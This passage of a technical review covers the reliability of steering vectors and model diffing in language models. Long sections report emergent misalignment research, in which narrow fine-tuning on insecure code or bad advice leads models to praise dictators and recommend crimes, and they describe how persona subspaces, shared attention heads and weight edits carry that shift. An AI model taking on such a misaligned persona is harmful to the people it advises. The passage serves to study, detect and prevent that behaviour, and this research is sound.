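Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors in Llama2-7B-Chat. For each behavior, they computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between activations for answers that showed the behavior and answers that did not. Vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99, but vectors computed from only 5 to 30 examples varied widely.

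Averaging explains this. Suppose each example's difference is a common vector μ plus noise of average squared length s². Two vectors averaged over separate sets of n examples then have a cosine of about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²/n).

If s² is 2.5 times ‖μ‖², the cosine is 0.67 for n = 5 and 0.99 for n = 250. The method has no random start and no training, so almost nothing else can make two attempts produce different vectors.

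Changing the method of analysis can also leave the direction nearly unchanged. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean difference with the direction that logistic regression uses to separate the two classes. Averaged over layers, the cosine between them was 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and 0.98 and 0.80 in a Qwen model with 27 billion. The cosine was lowest where the two classes overlapped most, because the overlap led logistic regression to turn away from the mean difference to classify more examples correctly. High agreement is expected, since both methods used the same activations and, with classes of equal size, the first gradient step of logistic regression from zero points along the mean difference.

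#### Changing the prompts

Changing the prompts changes the direction much more. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven types worked on average, and none was clearly best.

Part of the difference comes from where the activations were recorded. If the prompt included the answer, they were recorded at the answer token. Otherwise they were recorded at the last token before the answer, where the model is still preparing to answer. The three prompt types with the most similar vectors all included the answer, and the cosines between their vectors ranged from 0.61 to 0.86.

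The vectors match only in having similar average effects. Steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of test questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that behaviors that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

A direction can also be easy to reproduce and still control the behavior poorly. For the six behaviors that were hardest to steer, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about half of the questions, and its average effect was negative for some prompt types. The activation differences for individual examples varied widely in direction, and some were orthogonal to the steering vector. Averaging enough of these differences gives a stable direction, but it represents few of the examples well.

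Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship between separation and steerability across several model families. In synthetic data where the true feature direction was known, separation also closely tracked whether the extracted vector pointed in that direction. The results for language models are correlations, so they don't establish whether separation makes steering work.

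#### Optimizing the vector directly

Mean-difference methods take a direction from the activations that accompany a behavior. Other methods adjust a vector by gradient descent until the steered model is likely to produce a chosen text. Dunefsky and Cohan showed in 2025 that one example can be enough to learn such a vector, and Herbster and colleagues cite their finding that a vector learned from a single misaligned example generalizes broadly.

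Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared steering vectors built from mean differences with vectors found by optimization. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored it. They wanted the vectors to make the models mention the cue in their written reasoning. They built two vectors by each method, with one mean-difference vector coming from the model's own responses and the other from templates. All the vectors had the same length when added to the activations.

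In all three models, the optimized vectors were nearly orthogonal to the mean-difference vectors, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behavior does not require a shared direction. The clearest behavioral evidence comes from Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where each of the four vectors raised the share of responses mentioning the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

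However, the cosines come from a different set of questions, GPQA, where the mean-difference vector built from Gemma-3 12B's own responses raised the share by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. Vectors that do little or nothing will have similar effects whatever their directions. The cosines between methods on MMLU would be more informative. The experiments also lacked a useful control, a random vector of the same length.

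The size of a vector's effect depended more on the questions than on the vector. When Nguyen and colleagues applied a vector built for one cue or dataset to another, the size of the effect correlated with how steerable the new setting was (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but was almost unrelated to how well the vector had worked where it was built. Similar effects from different vectors may therefore partly reflect how easily the model changes its behavior on those questions.

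Comparing vectors from different layers can exaggerate their differences. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built on the BBH dataset and added at layer 3 had cosines of 0.04 to 0.17 with vectors for other datasets, which were added at layers 10 to 27, yet it still worked on MMLU. The layers in between may make the early vector similar to the later ones, as the layers of the Qwen model did with the code vectors. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the template vectors for the four cues at one middle layer, their average cosine was 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

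Optimized vectors can also differ in direction from seed to seed. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned, for example, that "City 12345" stands for London. A learned steering vector could supply this knowledge. In early layers, so could the difference between the activations for the real name and the codename. The learned vectors had low cosine similarity with this difference, and those trained with different seeds had low cosine similarity with each other.

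Random initialization could explain the differences between seeds, as it does for LoRA. The gradient of the loss with respect to a steering vector is a sum of terms Jᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the vector and g is the gradient at the logits. Each term is perpendicular to the null space of its J. If a direction stays in the null space of J for every training example, plain gradient descent never changes the vector's component along it, so that component keeps its random initial value. If the search started from zero, the component would stay at zero.

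Steering vectors added at several layers have even more room to differ in direction without differing in effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares vectors from several steering methods, some of which imitate the effect of a prompt.

Vectors trained for all layers at once had low cosine similarity with one another, even in layers where the activations closely matched those produced by a prompt. Vectors trained for a single layer were more similar to one another, but nearly orthogonal to the all-layer vectors. This makes sense because steering at one layer can make up for missing steering at another. If two neighboring layers passed the residual stream through unchanged, only the sum of their steering vectors would matter, so either vector could point in any direction as long as the other compensated.

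| What differed between the vectors | Cosine | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 200 to 500 examples (Braun and colleagues) | above 0.99 | – |
| Mean difference or logistic regression (Herbster and colleagues) | 0.80 to 0.99 | – |
| Type of prompt (Braun and colleagues) | 0.07 to 0.86 | Similar on average |
| Mean difference or principal component (Venkatesh and Kurapath) | −0.54 to 0.32 | Similar classifier scores |
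| Mean difference or optimization (Nguyen and colleagues) | −0.03 to 0.04 | Small on the questions used for the cosines |
| Search that forced vectors to be orthogonal | 0 | Similar, at about three times the original length |

### Cones of directions

Braun and colleagues list refusal among the behaviors that earlier researchers had represented by one direction in activation space. Others have since described refusal by a cone of several directions. A cone contains every vector of the form

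c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₖbₖ, with every cᵢ at least 0,

where b₁ to bₖ are its edges. With two perpendicular edges, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The claim is that any direction inside the cone produces the behavior, so two effective vectors can be orthogonal and every mixture of them also works.

A cone differs from a subspace, such as the persona subspace found by model diffing, because a subspace also contains the negative of each of its vectors. If a cone's edges are perpendicular, no two vectors inside it can have a negative cosine, so the sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 could not both belong to one.

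Finding a cone does not rule out a single underlying direction. Suppose a behavior appears whenever a steering vector has a component of at least m along one direction g. The vectors that work then fill everything beyond a flat boundary, and they include many orthogonal ones if they can be long enough. With a maximum length R, each needs a cosine of at least m/R with g, so the number of orthogonal vectors that work is at most

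(R/m)².

If the effect depends on a single direction, and the vectors can be at most twice as long as the shortest one that works, then no more than four orthogonal vectors can produce it. Finding five would be evidence against this simple account, provided the search had found the shortest vector. The code vectors had a length of about 20 and the original had a length of 7, which would allow only eight orthogonal vectors if nothing shorter than the original worked. The search found about 800, so either a much shorter code vector also works or the effect does not depend on one direction in this simple way.

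## What model diffing finds shared between separately fine-tuned models

In model diffing, researchers study a change that training has made, rather than adding a direction themselves as they do in steering. They compare the internals of a model before and after fine-tuning, or of two fine-tuned models. The simplest method is to run both models on the same text and subtract one's activations from the other's, as Ying and colleagues did with the brain-activity adapters.

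Those adapters all learned from the same recordings, so their effects may have agreed because they had a common target. Emergent misalignment allows a harder test, because models trained on quite different data develop the same broad behavior.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow training data

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. Nadaf (2026) recounts their main result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Fine-tuning a model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone did not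 cause it.

Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Most of the comparisons below use their released models or new models trained on their data.

The models match only in the weakest of the three senses of "same behavior". Researchers use another language model to score each answer for alignment and coherence, then calculate the share of coherent answers that score below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

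### Traces of the training data in activation differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They took the difference between each pair's activations halfway through the network and averaged it across texts for each of the first five tokens. The average differences showed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, translating the difference into words gave "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

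An AI agent received these activation results and could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Six of the 33 models had emergent misalignment, and for three of these the activation results alone were enough to detect bad training data or abnormal behavior.

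A fine-tuned model of this kind behaves partly as if it had a built-in steering vector, because fine-tuning pushes its activations in much the same direction whatever the text. Minder and colleagues attribute this push to overfitting. If every training example is about the same subject, a constant push toward that subject lowers the loss. In three models that had learned false facts, undoing the change along this direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning data. In two of the three, it also lowered the loss on ordinary text.

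The traces faded when the fine-tuning data included unrelated text, and broad chat training left almost none. So a strong direction shared by narrowly trained models may have no counterpart in models trained on varied data.

The push toward stocks also shows that part of each model's shift is specific to its training subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the shifts on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts occupied subspaces with moderate to high overlap. Narrow training had therefore changed the processing of both kinds of prompt in similar ways, which also helps explain the broad behavior.

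### One activation shift in three models

Nadaf compared Turner and colleagues' medical, financial and sports models, which are LoRA edits of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The models' activation shifts had an average sharing score of 0.90 over 24 layers, where 1 means the same direction. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11. Read as cosines, these scores correspond to angles of about 26 and 84 degrees. Nadaf calculated both scores after subtracting a common component, which lowered the random adapters' score from 0.16 to 0.11 and left the fine-tuned models' score almost unchanged.

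This agreement is in activation space and does not determine the angle between the weight edits. The control uses random adapters, which have learned nothing, so the comparison also does not show how similar the shifts would be in models trained on good medical and financial advice.

Training on one subject changed the answers on another. Nadaf measured a margin in nats, defined as the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. Fine-tuning on financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats, and fine-tuning on medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. A mixture of harmless data also raised the margin by 38 nats on a related set of questions, so bad data doesn't explain all of these rises.

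#### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf also looked in the original model for the source of the shared shift. He had the model generate a reply, then ran the model on that exact reply twice, once with a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. Since the reply was identical both times, the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

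From these differences, Nadaf built a four-dimensional subspace each for medicine, finance, sports and code. The overlap score between subjects was 0.513, whereas random subspaces of that size would score 0.0008. Nadaf calls the common part a persona subspace because it encodes who seems to be writing.

Contrasting formal with casual writing produced subspaces that overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high overlap between subjects is not specific to persona. But only 18 percent of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, which makes it unlikely that the method found only writing style.

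### The same subspace in activations and in weights

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace at one layer, the operation is

h ← h − QQᵀh.

The operation removes at most four of the 5,120 directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf applied it on every pass through the network during training and switched it off before testing, so the result reflects what the weights had learned.

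| What Nadaf did with the persona subspace | Space | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed it from activations throughout fine-tuning | Activation space | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Removed it from activations of a finished model as it answered | Activation space | 17.7% | 27.9% with no removal, 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
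| Added its main direction to the original model's activations | Activation space | 45.4% | 0% with a random vector |
| Removed it from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | Weight space | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Kept only the part of the weight gradient inside it | Weight space | 11.5% | 26.7% with the full gradient |

The 45.4 percent came from adding a vector 30 percent as long as a typical activation at each of the three layers. Shorter vectors had smaller effects, and the next length up made most answers incoherent.

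The experiments that gave 0.0 and 26.6 percent differ in more than the space. The adapters edited seven kinds of weight matrix in the activation experiment but only two in the weight experiment, the attention and feed-forward output matrices, which write to the residual stream. Each result is therefore best compared with its own control. Still, the two unfiltered runs had similar rates, which makes it less likely that the choice of matrices explains the whole difference.

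Removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning its narrow task. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave the bad financial advice it was trained to give on about 90 percent of test questions, while the model trained without the subspace never did. Both measurements use the same alignment grades, so anything that made all answers more aligned would lower both. Removing the subspace may have blocked misalignment specifically, or it may have prevented the model from taking on any bad character.

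The random control is also weaker than it looks, because a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average 4/5,120, or 0.08 percent, of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains more. Removing a random subspace therefore takes away less of what the model uses. Minder and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using the difference between two real activations as the control direction. All of Nadaf's results also come from one model with 14 billion weights, edited with LoRA.

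#### Deleting the direction after training

Nadaf next tried to repair finished models by deleting the part of each weight edit that writes to the persona subspace. This part made up only 0.3 percent of the edit, hardly more than expected by chance. The subspaces from the three layers together span 12 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain 12/5,120, or 0.23 percent, of an edit's squared length.

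Deleting that part lowered the misalignment margin by 0.03 to 0.15 nats in the three models. The edits had raised it by about 30 nats, so the deletion undid at most 0.5 percent of the effect.

In another attempt, Nadaf started with the original model, deleted the persona subspace from the outputs of six weight matrices, and measured how large an activation push it took to bring out misaligned answers. The edited model needed the same size push as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97 percent of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

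### Why copying an activation direction into the weights fails

An activation moves when a layer's own weights change, and also when the layer's input changes. Let x be the input to a layer in the original model and x + δx its input after fine-tuning has edited earlier layers. The change in the layer's output is

(W + ΔW)(x + δx) − Wx = ΔW(x + δx) + Wδx.

For a direction p in activation space, the component of this change along p is

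pᵀΔW(x + δx) + pᵀWδx.

Deleting p from the outputs of the edit makes the first term zero. The second term remains because the original matrix W can turn the input change δx into movement along p, even if the earlier-layer edits that caused δx wrote nothing along p.

A small example shows how little the deletion can achieve. Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. Fine-tuning edits an early layer so that it writes a vector a. A later layer, which fine-tuning leaves alone, reads the component of a along q and adds five times that amount along p. The total movement along p is then

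a·p + 5(a·q) = a·(p + 5q).

Training increases this movement most efficiently by writing along p + 5q. The edit a = p + 5q produces a movement of 26. Deleting its component along p leaves 5q, which still produces a movement of 25. The deletion removes 4 percent of both the edit's squared length and its effect.

In general, the effective output direction for an edit to an earlier layer is Jᵀp, where J is the Jacobian from that layer's output to the layer where researchers measure p. This direction varies by layer and can change with the input. One direction in activation space therefore corresponds to many directions in weight space, and using p itself for every layer is correct only if the layers in between pass their input through unchanged.

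By contrast, removing p from the activations blocks both the direct and indirect routes, because every route has to pass through the residual stream at that point. During training, it also blocks the gradient that would otherwise train earlier layers to use either route.

This fits the last row of the table. A model whose edits can write only inside the persona subspace still has the direct route to misalignment and reached 11.5 percent, while a model whose edits cannot write there has the indirect routes and reached 26.6 percent.

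The example also shows how separate edits can produce the same shift. The edits a = 5.2q and a = 26p are orthogonal, but both move the activation after the later layer by 26 along p. Comparing the models' activations there would show the same shift, even though the cosine between the weight edits is zero.

Nadaf has not computed Jᵀp, which would take one backward pass through the network per test item. The failed repairs therefore rule out only edits that copy the activation direction into the weights. Even the right Jacobian may not be enough for a large edit, because it describes only small changes to the original model. Nadaf also measured the cosine between each of the three finished weight edits and the weight direction that raises the misalignment margin fastest at the start of training. The cosines were between 0.0028 and 0.0037, or about 89.8 degrees. A random edit would have a cosine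 of around 0.00001, so the alignment is greater than chance, but the first training step on harmless chat was better aligned, at 0.024.

### What the weight edits have in common

The edits share some output directions, though these are not copies of the persona subspace. Nadaf took the four strongest output directions from each of the three released adapters and combined them into an eight-dimensional "write core". In a new model trained on risky financial advice, 17.1 percent of the squared length of the LoRA B matrices lay in this core, compared with 0.16 percent expected by chance.

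Part of this agreement may come from shared data, because one of the three adapters behind the core was also trained on risky financial advice. A new run on a subject that none of the three adapters was trained on would better test whether the core is shared across subjects.

Two edits can be nearly orthogonal even with a hundredfold concentration in the same output subspace. If that subspace holds 17.1 percent of each edit's squared length, it can add at most 0.171 to their cosine. It adds that much only if the edits also match on the input side, where LoRA runs with different seeds tend to differ.

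Moving the original model's weights along the write core's eight directions gave a summed curvature 6.9 times that of a random core, so the shared part of the edits does affect the model. But fine-tuning may favor directions with strong effects whatever the data. Nadaf did not build a core from harmless fine-tuning runs, which would show whether the high curvature has anything to do with misalignment.

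Preventing a new fine-tuning run from writing to the core had a small effect. The misalignment margin fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random core, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6 to 20.9 percent. The evidence is borderline, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033 when Nadaf treated every test item as independent and 0.052 with items grouped by prompt. The constraint also made the model much less likely to write villains' dialogue or explain malware on request. Nadaf interprets the persona subspace and the write core as two sides of one structure, but has not measured the overlap between them, and nobody has tried deleting the write core from a finished model.

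Other researchers have found common structure in weight space. Nadaf cites Arturi and colleagues (2025), who reported that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. Altaf's full fine-tuning runs showed that subspaces can overlap while the cosine between whole edits stays small. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites Fierro and Roger, who found that edits causing emergent misalignment align with shared misaligned directions in weight space.

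#### Removing individual weights before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues looked for shared weights instead of shared directions. They took misaligned answers from a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject and gave each weight in the network the score

Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ,

where L is the loss on those answers. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the answers less likely. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, sparing those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and only then fine-tuned the model on harmful data.

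The pruned models learned the narrow behavior but showed much less broad misalignment. In most cases this also worked across subjects. For example, pruning weights found with medical advice could reduce the misalignment caused by training on financial advice. Pruning random weights did not have this effect. Pruning the weights the model needed to comply with harmful requests did not either, which suggests that emergent misalignment relies on other weights.

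These results are more encouraging for weight editing than Nadaf's. One likely reason is that Orgad and colleagues choose weights by their gradient, which depends on everything the later layers do with a change, while copying p into the weights ignores those layers. They also prune before harmful training, whereas Nadaf's failed repairs came after it, so their experiment does not show that the same pruning would repair a model that is already misaligned.

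### Attention heads that recur in three models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether three misaligned models rely on the same attention heads. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports data.

For each model, they first averaged the difference between its activations for misaligned and aligned answers to 50 questions, which gave a misalignment direction at every layer. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned toward that layer's misalignment direction. They ranked all 368 heads before layer 23 by this measure.

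Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. If each model's top five had been drawn at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. The full rankings agreed less closely, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.60.

To test whether the heads that rank similarly across models matter for behavior, Haseeb and Tahir intervened as each model wrote its answers, replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

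| Share of misaligned answers | Medical model | Financial model | Sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The effect was large in the financial and sports models. In the medical model, random replacement also lowered the rate a little, and replacing the selected heads lowered it by only 10.6 percentage points more. Coherence did not fall in any of the models.

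They then exchanged the outputs of the three recurring heads between models and measured how much more likely a fixed misaligned answer was than an aligned one. Substituting the original model's head outputs lowered this preference, and substituting those of another misaligned model recovered between 59 and 119 percent of the drop. Transfer was weakest from the medical model to the financial one. The heads therefore have similar effects in all three models, at least on these answers.

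The test used only one base model and nine prompts for both the replacement and the transfer. The medical model wrote all the fixed answers, including those used to compute the misalignment directions, which could make the three directions look more alike. All three runs also used the same optimizer seed. If that seed also set LoRA's starting matrices, the edits began with the same restrictions on their inputs, and runs with different seeds might share fewer heads.

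Separately fine-tuned models can share heads even if training changed those heads in different ways. A head's output can change because its own weights changed or because edits in earlier layers changed its input. Haseeb and Tahir's method copies the combined result of both effects, so it can't identify which weights caused it. The recurring heads could be where the original network gathers signals that each fine-tuning run produces in a different way.

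### Full fine-tuning does not always use the persona direction

All of these comparisons between separately trained misaligned models use LoRA. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code, using Qwen2.5-32B. LoRA made 3.4 percent of answers misaligned, and full fine-tuning 0.3 percent. The activation shift had a cosine of +0.17 with the paper's persona direction after rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. But the signs depended on the method used to build the direction. With a second version of the direction, all the cosines in the instruction-tuned model were negative, although full fine-tuning still had the lowest value.

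The difference between methods also depended on the data. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, at about 19 percent. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank edit has too little capacity to learn insecure coding directly, so adopting a bad persona is a useful shortcut, while a full edit can learn the code without the persona.

Intervention experiments suggest that the persona direction helps cause misalignment. Transferring it from one model to another that shared only its pretraining made 2.8 percent of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. In a model trained on openly harmful data, removing the model's own persona direction cut misalignment from 21 to 10 percent. A persona vector built by a different procedure also produced broad misalignment, even though it overlapped only modestly with this direction.

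But when they steered a model away from the direction during full fine-tuning on medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent. In a model with 7 billion weights, it rose from about 24 to 50 percent, while random vectors of the same length did not raise it. Nadaf describes their explanation as compensation, meaning that subtracting the direction pushes training to add it back. If the weights learn to add the direction, the model has more of it than before once the steering stops. Nadaf's projection does not push training this way, because it removes whatever the weights add along the subspace.

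## Relations between edits that repeat across runs

If researchers train edits for many behaviors from one random start and then repeat the training from another, each edit may be nearly orthogonal to its counterpart in the other run. The angles between edits in the first run can still match the angles between their counterparts in the second.

The earlier example of a layer with four inputs shows how. One run could respond only along a₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the other only along a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1). If both runs learn to add an output y for one behavior and an output z for another, the edits are

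½ya₁ᵀ and ½za₁ᵀ in the first run, ½ya₂ᵀ and ½za₂ᵀ in the second.

Within each run, the cosine between the two edits is cos(y, z). Between runs, every cosine is 0 because a₁·a₂ = 0. LoRA behaves similarly when A is nearly frozen. A new starting matrix multiplies every expected cosine by r/d, so the cosines between runs are tiny but keep their relative sizes.

### A map of 134 personality traits

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) tests this on a large set of edits. The only available write-up is a working draft dated 8 September 2026, with several experiments still pending. The project's online notes give more detail. The study follows *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained adapters to strengthen or weaken five broad personality traits.

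The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B for each of 134 adjectives, such as kind, timid and careless. One hundred are standard markers of the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists often use to describe personality. Each dimension has twenty markers, ten for its high end and ten for its low end. The other 34 adjectives come from a lexicon of 2,818 trait words.

For each adjective, a language model wrote a character description of 120 to 200 words. A teacher model then answered prompts both as that character and as its opposite, and direct preference optimization trained the adapter to prefer the in-character answers. According to the project's *Construction* page, every adapter used the same 445 prompts, 13 training steps and starting matrix A.

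The researchers used the edits' factors to compute the exact inner product of every pair of edits, summed over 248 weight matrices. This gave a 134 by 134 table of cosines in weight space. The cosine averaged 0.24 between adjectives from the same end of a Big Five dimension and −0.08 between adjectives from opposite ends.

#### Forty traits trained again

The researchers then retrained 40 of the traits on the same data, with a new starting matrix and a new data order. The average cosine between a trait's two edits was 0.018, an angle of 89 degrees. The average between edits for different traits was 0.0013 to 0.0018, depending on the version of the comparison. Each of the 40 new edits was still closer to its own original than to any of the other 133 originals. Random guessing would have matched 0.3 of the 40 correctly on average.

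The rest of the table repeated too. The cosine between trait i in one run and trait j in the other had a correlation of 0.997 with the cosine between i and j within the first run. The *Geometry* page on the companion site for Personality in weight space gives this correlation as 0.995. The slope of the relation was 0.0265, close to the r/d prediction of 64/2,560, or 0.025.

The prediction holds here because training was so short that A moved by only about 1.5 percent of its length. The training objective affected the arrangement more than the random start did. *Weight-space geometry* reports a correlation of 0.954 when the seed stayed the same and only the objective changed.

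The fitted line is less accurate for the repeated traits themselves. An edit has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the line predicts 0.0265 for a trait and its copy, but the measured value is a third lower. The new data order probably explains part of the gap. In *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, a predecessor of the study, two runs on one trait with the same starting A but a different data order had a cosine of 0.855, compared with 0.099 for different traits.

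Cosines between runs can't be compared directly with cosines within one run, because only those between runs contain the factor r/d. *The null control arms* describes an automatic check in the project's analysis that made this mistake. It compared the 0.017 between two copies of a trait, measured between runs, with the 0.247 between different traits from the same end of a dimension, measured within one run, and concluded that the whole arrangement was "seed noise". Multiplying 0.247 by the factor, 0.0265, puts it on the same scale, at 0.0065. Two copies of a trait are then about 2.5 times as similar as two related traits, and the researchers overruled the verdict.

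#### What creates the arrangement

Two sets of 100 control adapters help separate the possible causes. For the first set, the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in half of each trait's pairs, so each adapter had no consistent preference to learn. This removed the Big Five pattern. With signs adjusted for opposite ends of a dimension, the difference between the average cosine within dimensions and the average between dimensions fell from 0.12 to 0.0001.

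The edits also spread out in all directions. The participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

estimates how many dimensions a set of edits fills, where each λ is the variance along one principal component. It was 26 for the real adapters and 99 for the shuffled ones, out of at most 100.

The second control paired each trait name with another trait's intact data, so the adapter called "active", for example, learned to be thrifty. The participation ratio was 24, close to the original adapters' value, but the arrangement no longer matched the names. Relabeling the adapters by their data recovered the original personality factors almost exactly. This was nearly guaranteed, since these adapters had the same data and starting matrix as the originals, but it confirms that consistent preferences produce the structure and that the content of the data determines where each edit lies.

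The first versions of the controls used the wrong training objective, but retraining them barely changed the main results. The retrained shuffled adapters clustered slightly by dimension (p = 0.001), and nobody has explained why.

#### The same arrangement in activation space

Weight edits and activation vectors have no coordinates in common, but the cosines between pairs of edits can be compared with the cosines between the corresponding pairs of vectors. The researchers prompted the unedited model with each character description, averaged its activations over answers to 64 questions, and subtracted its average activations without a description. At layer 16, the cosines between these 134 activation vectors correlated at 0.70 with the cosines between the weight edits. The edits and vectors used the same descriptions, so some of the correlation could come from the descriptions' wording.

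The researchers also applied 72 evenly spread directions from a three-dimensional part of weight space and had a language model rate the answers on five personality scales. Directions separated by smaller angles produced more similar ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But when the researchers mixed several directions, the result typically missed the sum of the separate effects by about half. The draft also gives no ratings for the 40 retrained adapters, so the only evidence that they behave like the originals is that they learned from the same data.

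### A second stage that breaks the r/d rule

After the preference training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 12,000 transcripts it had written in character. This second stage used a new adapter with its own starting matrix, again shared by all traits.

The first-stage and second-stage edits for the same trait were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.0002. However, *Structure of the stage-two adapter space* reports that once each stage's average edit was subtracted, the cosines between different traits' edits in one stage correlated at 0.81 with those in the other. The arrangement therefore persisted across changes in starting matrix, training method and training text, although it was much fainter. All the second-stage edits shared a large component, which made up about 15 percent of their squared length. Adding this component to the original model made it answer in the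 first person, as a character with feelings.

The final adapter for each trait is the first-stage edit plus a quarter of the second-stage edit. These two parts are orthogonal and equal in length, so adding the second turns every edit by 45 degrees. The pattern of cosines between edits hardly changes, and the cosines before and after the addition correlate at 0.99. This is because the cosine between two merged edits is the average of their first-stage and second-stage cosines. The second-stage cosines vary too little from pair to pair to change the pattern.

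The researchers repeated both stages for 15 traits from a new random start. *Full OCT persona replication* gives the cosines between seeds, all in weight space:

| Edits | Same trait | Traits of different dimensions | Matched to own original | Weakest same-trait cosine minus strongest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.018 | 0.002 | 40 of 40 | +0.0001 |
| Second stage | 0.067 | 0.014 | 15 of 15 | −0.0089 |
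| Both merged | 0.043 | 0.008 | 15 of 15 | −0.0030 |

Ranking the candidates for each edit by cosine matched every edit to its original. In the last two rows, though, some pairs of different traits had a higher cosine than some copies of the same trait, so no single cutoff could have separated copies from non-copies.

The second-stage slope is harder to explain. *Weight-space geometry* reports it as 0.116, which is 4.6 times r/d, and lists it as unexplained. *Full OCT persona replication* reports 0.032 for the same edits, apparently because it uses the cosines between merged edits as its baseline. *Structure of the stage-two adapter space* suggests that the large common part raises all the cosines between seeds. But raising every cosine by the same amount does not change the slope of a fitted line unless the line is forced through the origin.

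Movement of A may be a better explanation. The second stage took more than 300 steps, compared with 13 in the first, and *Stage-two geometry* reports that A moved by 10 percent of its length, compared with 1.5 percent. In the rank-one model of LoRA training discussed earlier, moving A by 2.5 percent would be enough to raise the expected cosine from 0.025 to 0.115. That model overestimates the effect, because it also predicts a nearly threefold rise in the first stage, where the slope stayed close to r/d. The real movement is presumably spread over many directions.

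*Stage-two geometry* also reports that the row spaces of the two second-stage A matrices have an overlap score of 0.022, no higher than random row spaces would have. This is weak evidence against the explanation because, as in the CLIP example, the score can miss a tilt toward one important input direction.

### Detecting a bad fine-tune from its weights

The personality study gives some reason to think that people who host adapters made by strangers could spot a harmful one without running it. An edit at 89 degrees from a reference can still be recognizable, provided the reference came from similar data and training. A new adapter may therefore be harmful even if its cosine with a known harmful adapter is near zero.

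The study also has a way to match adapters with data. If u is a unit direction in weight space, the rate at which the log probability of an answer y to a prompt q changes along u is

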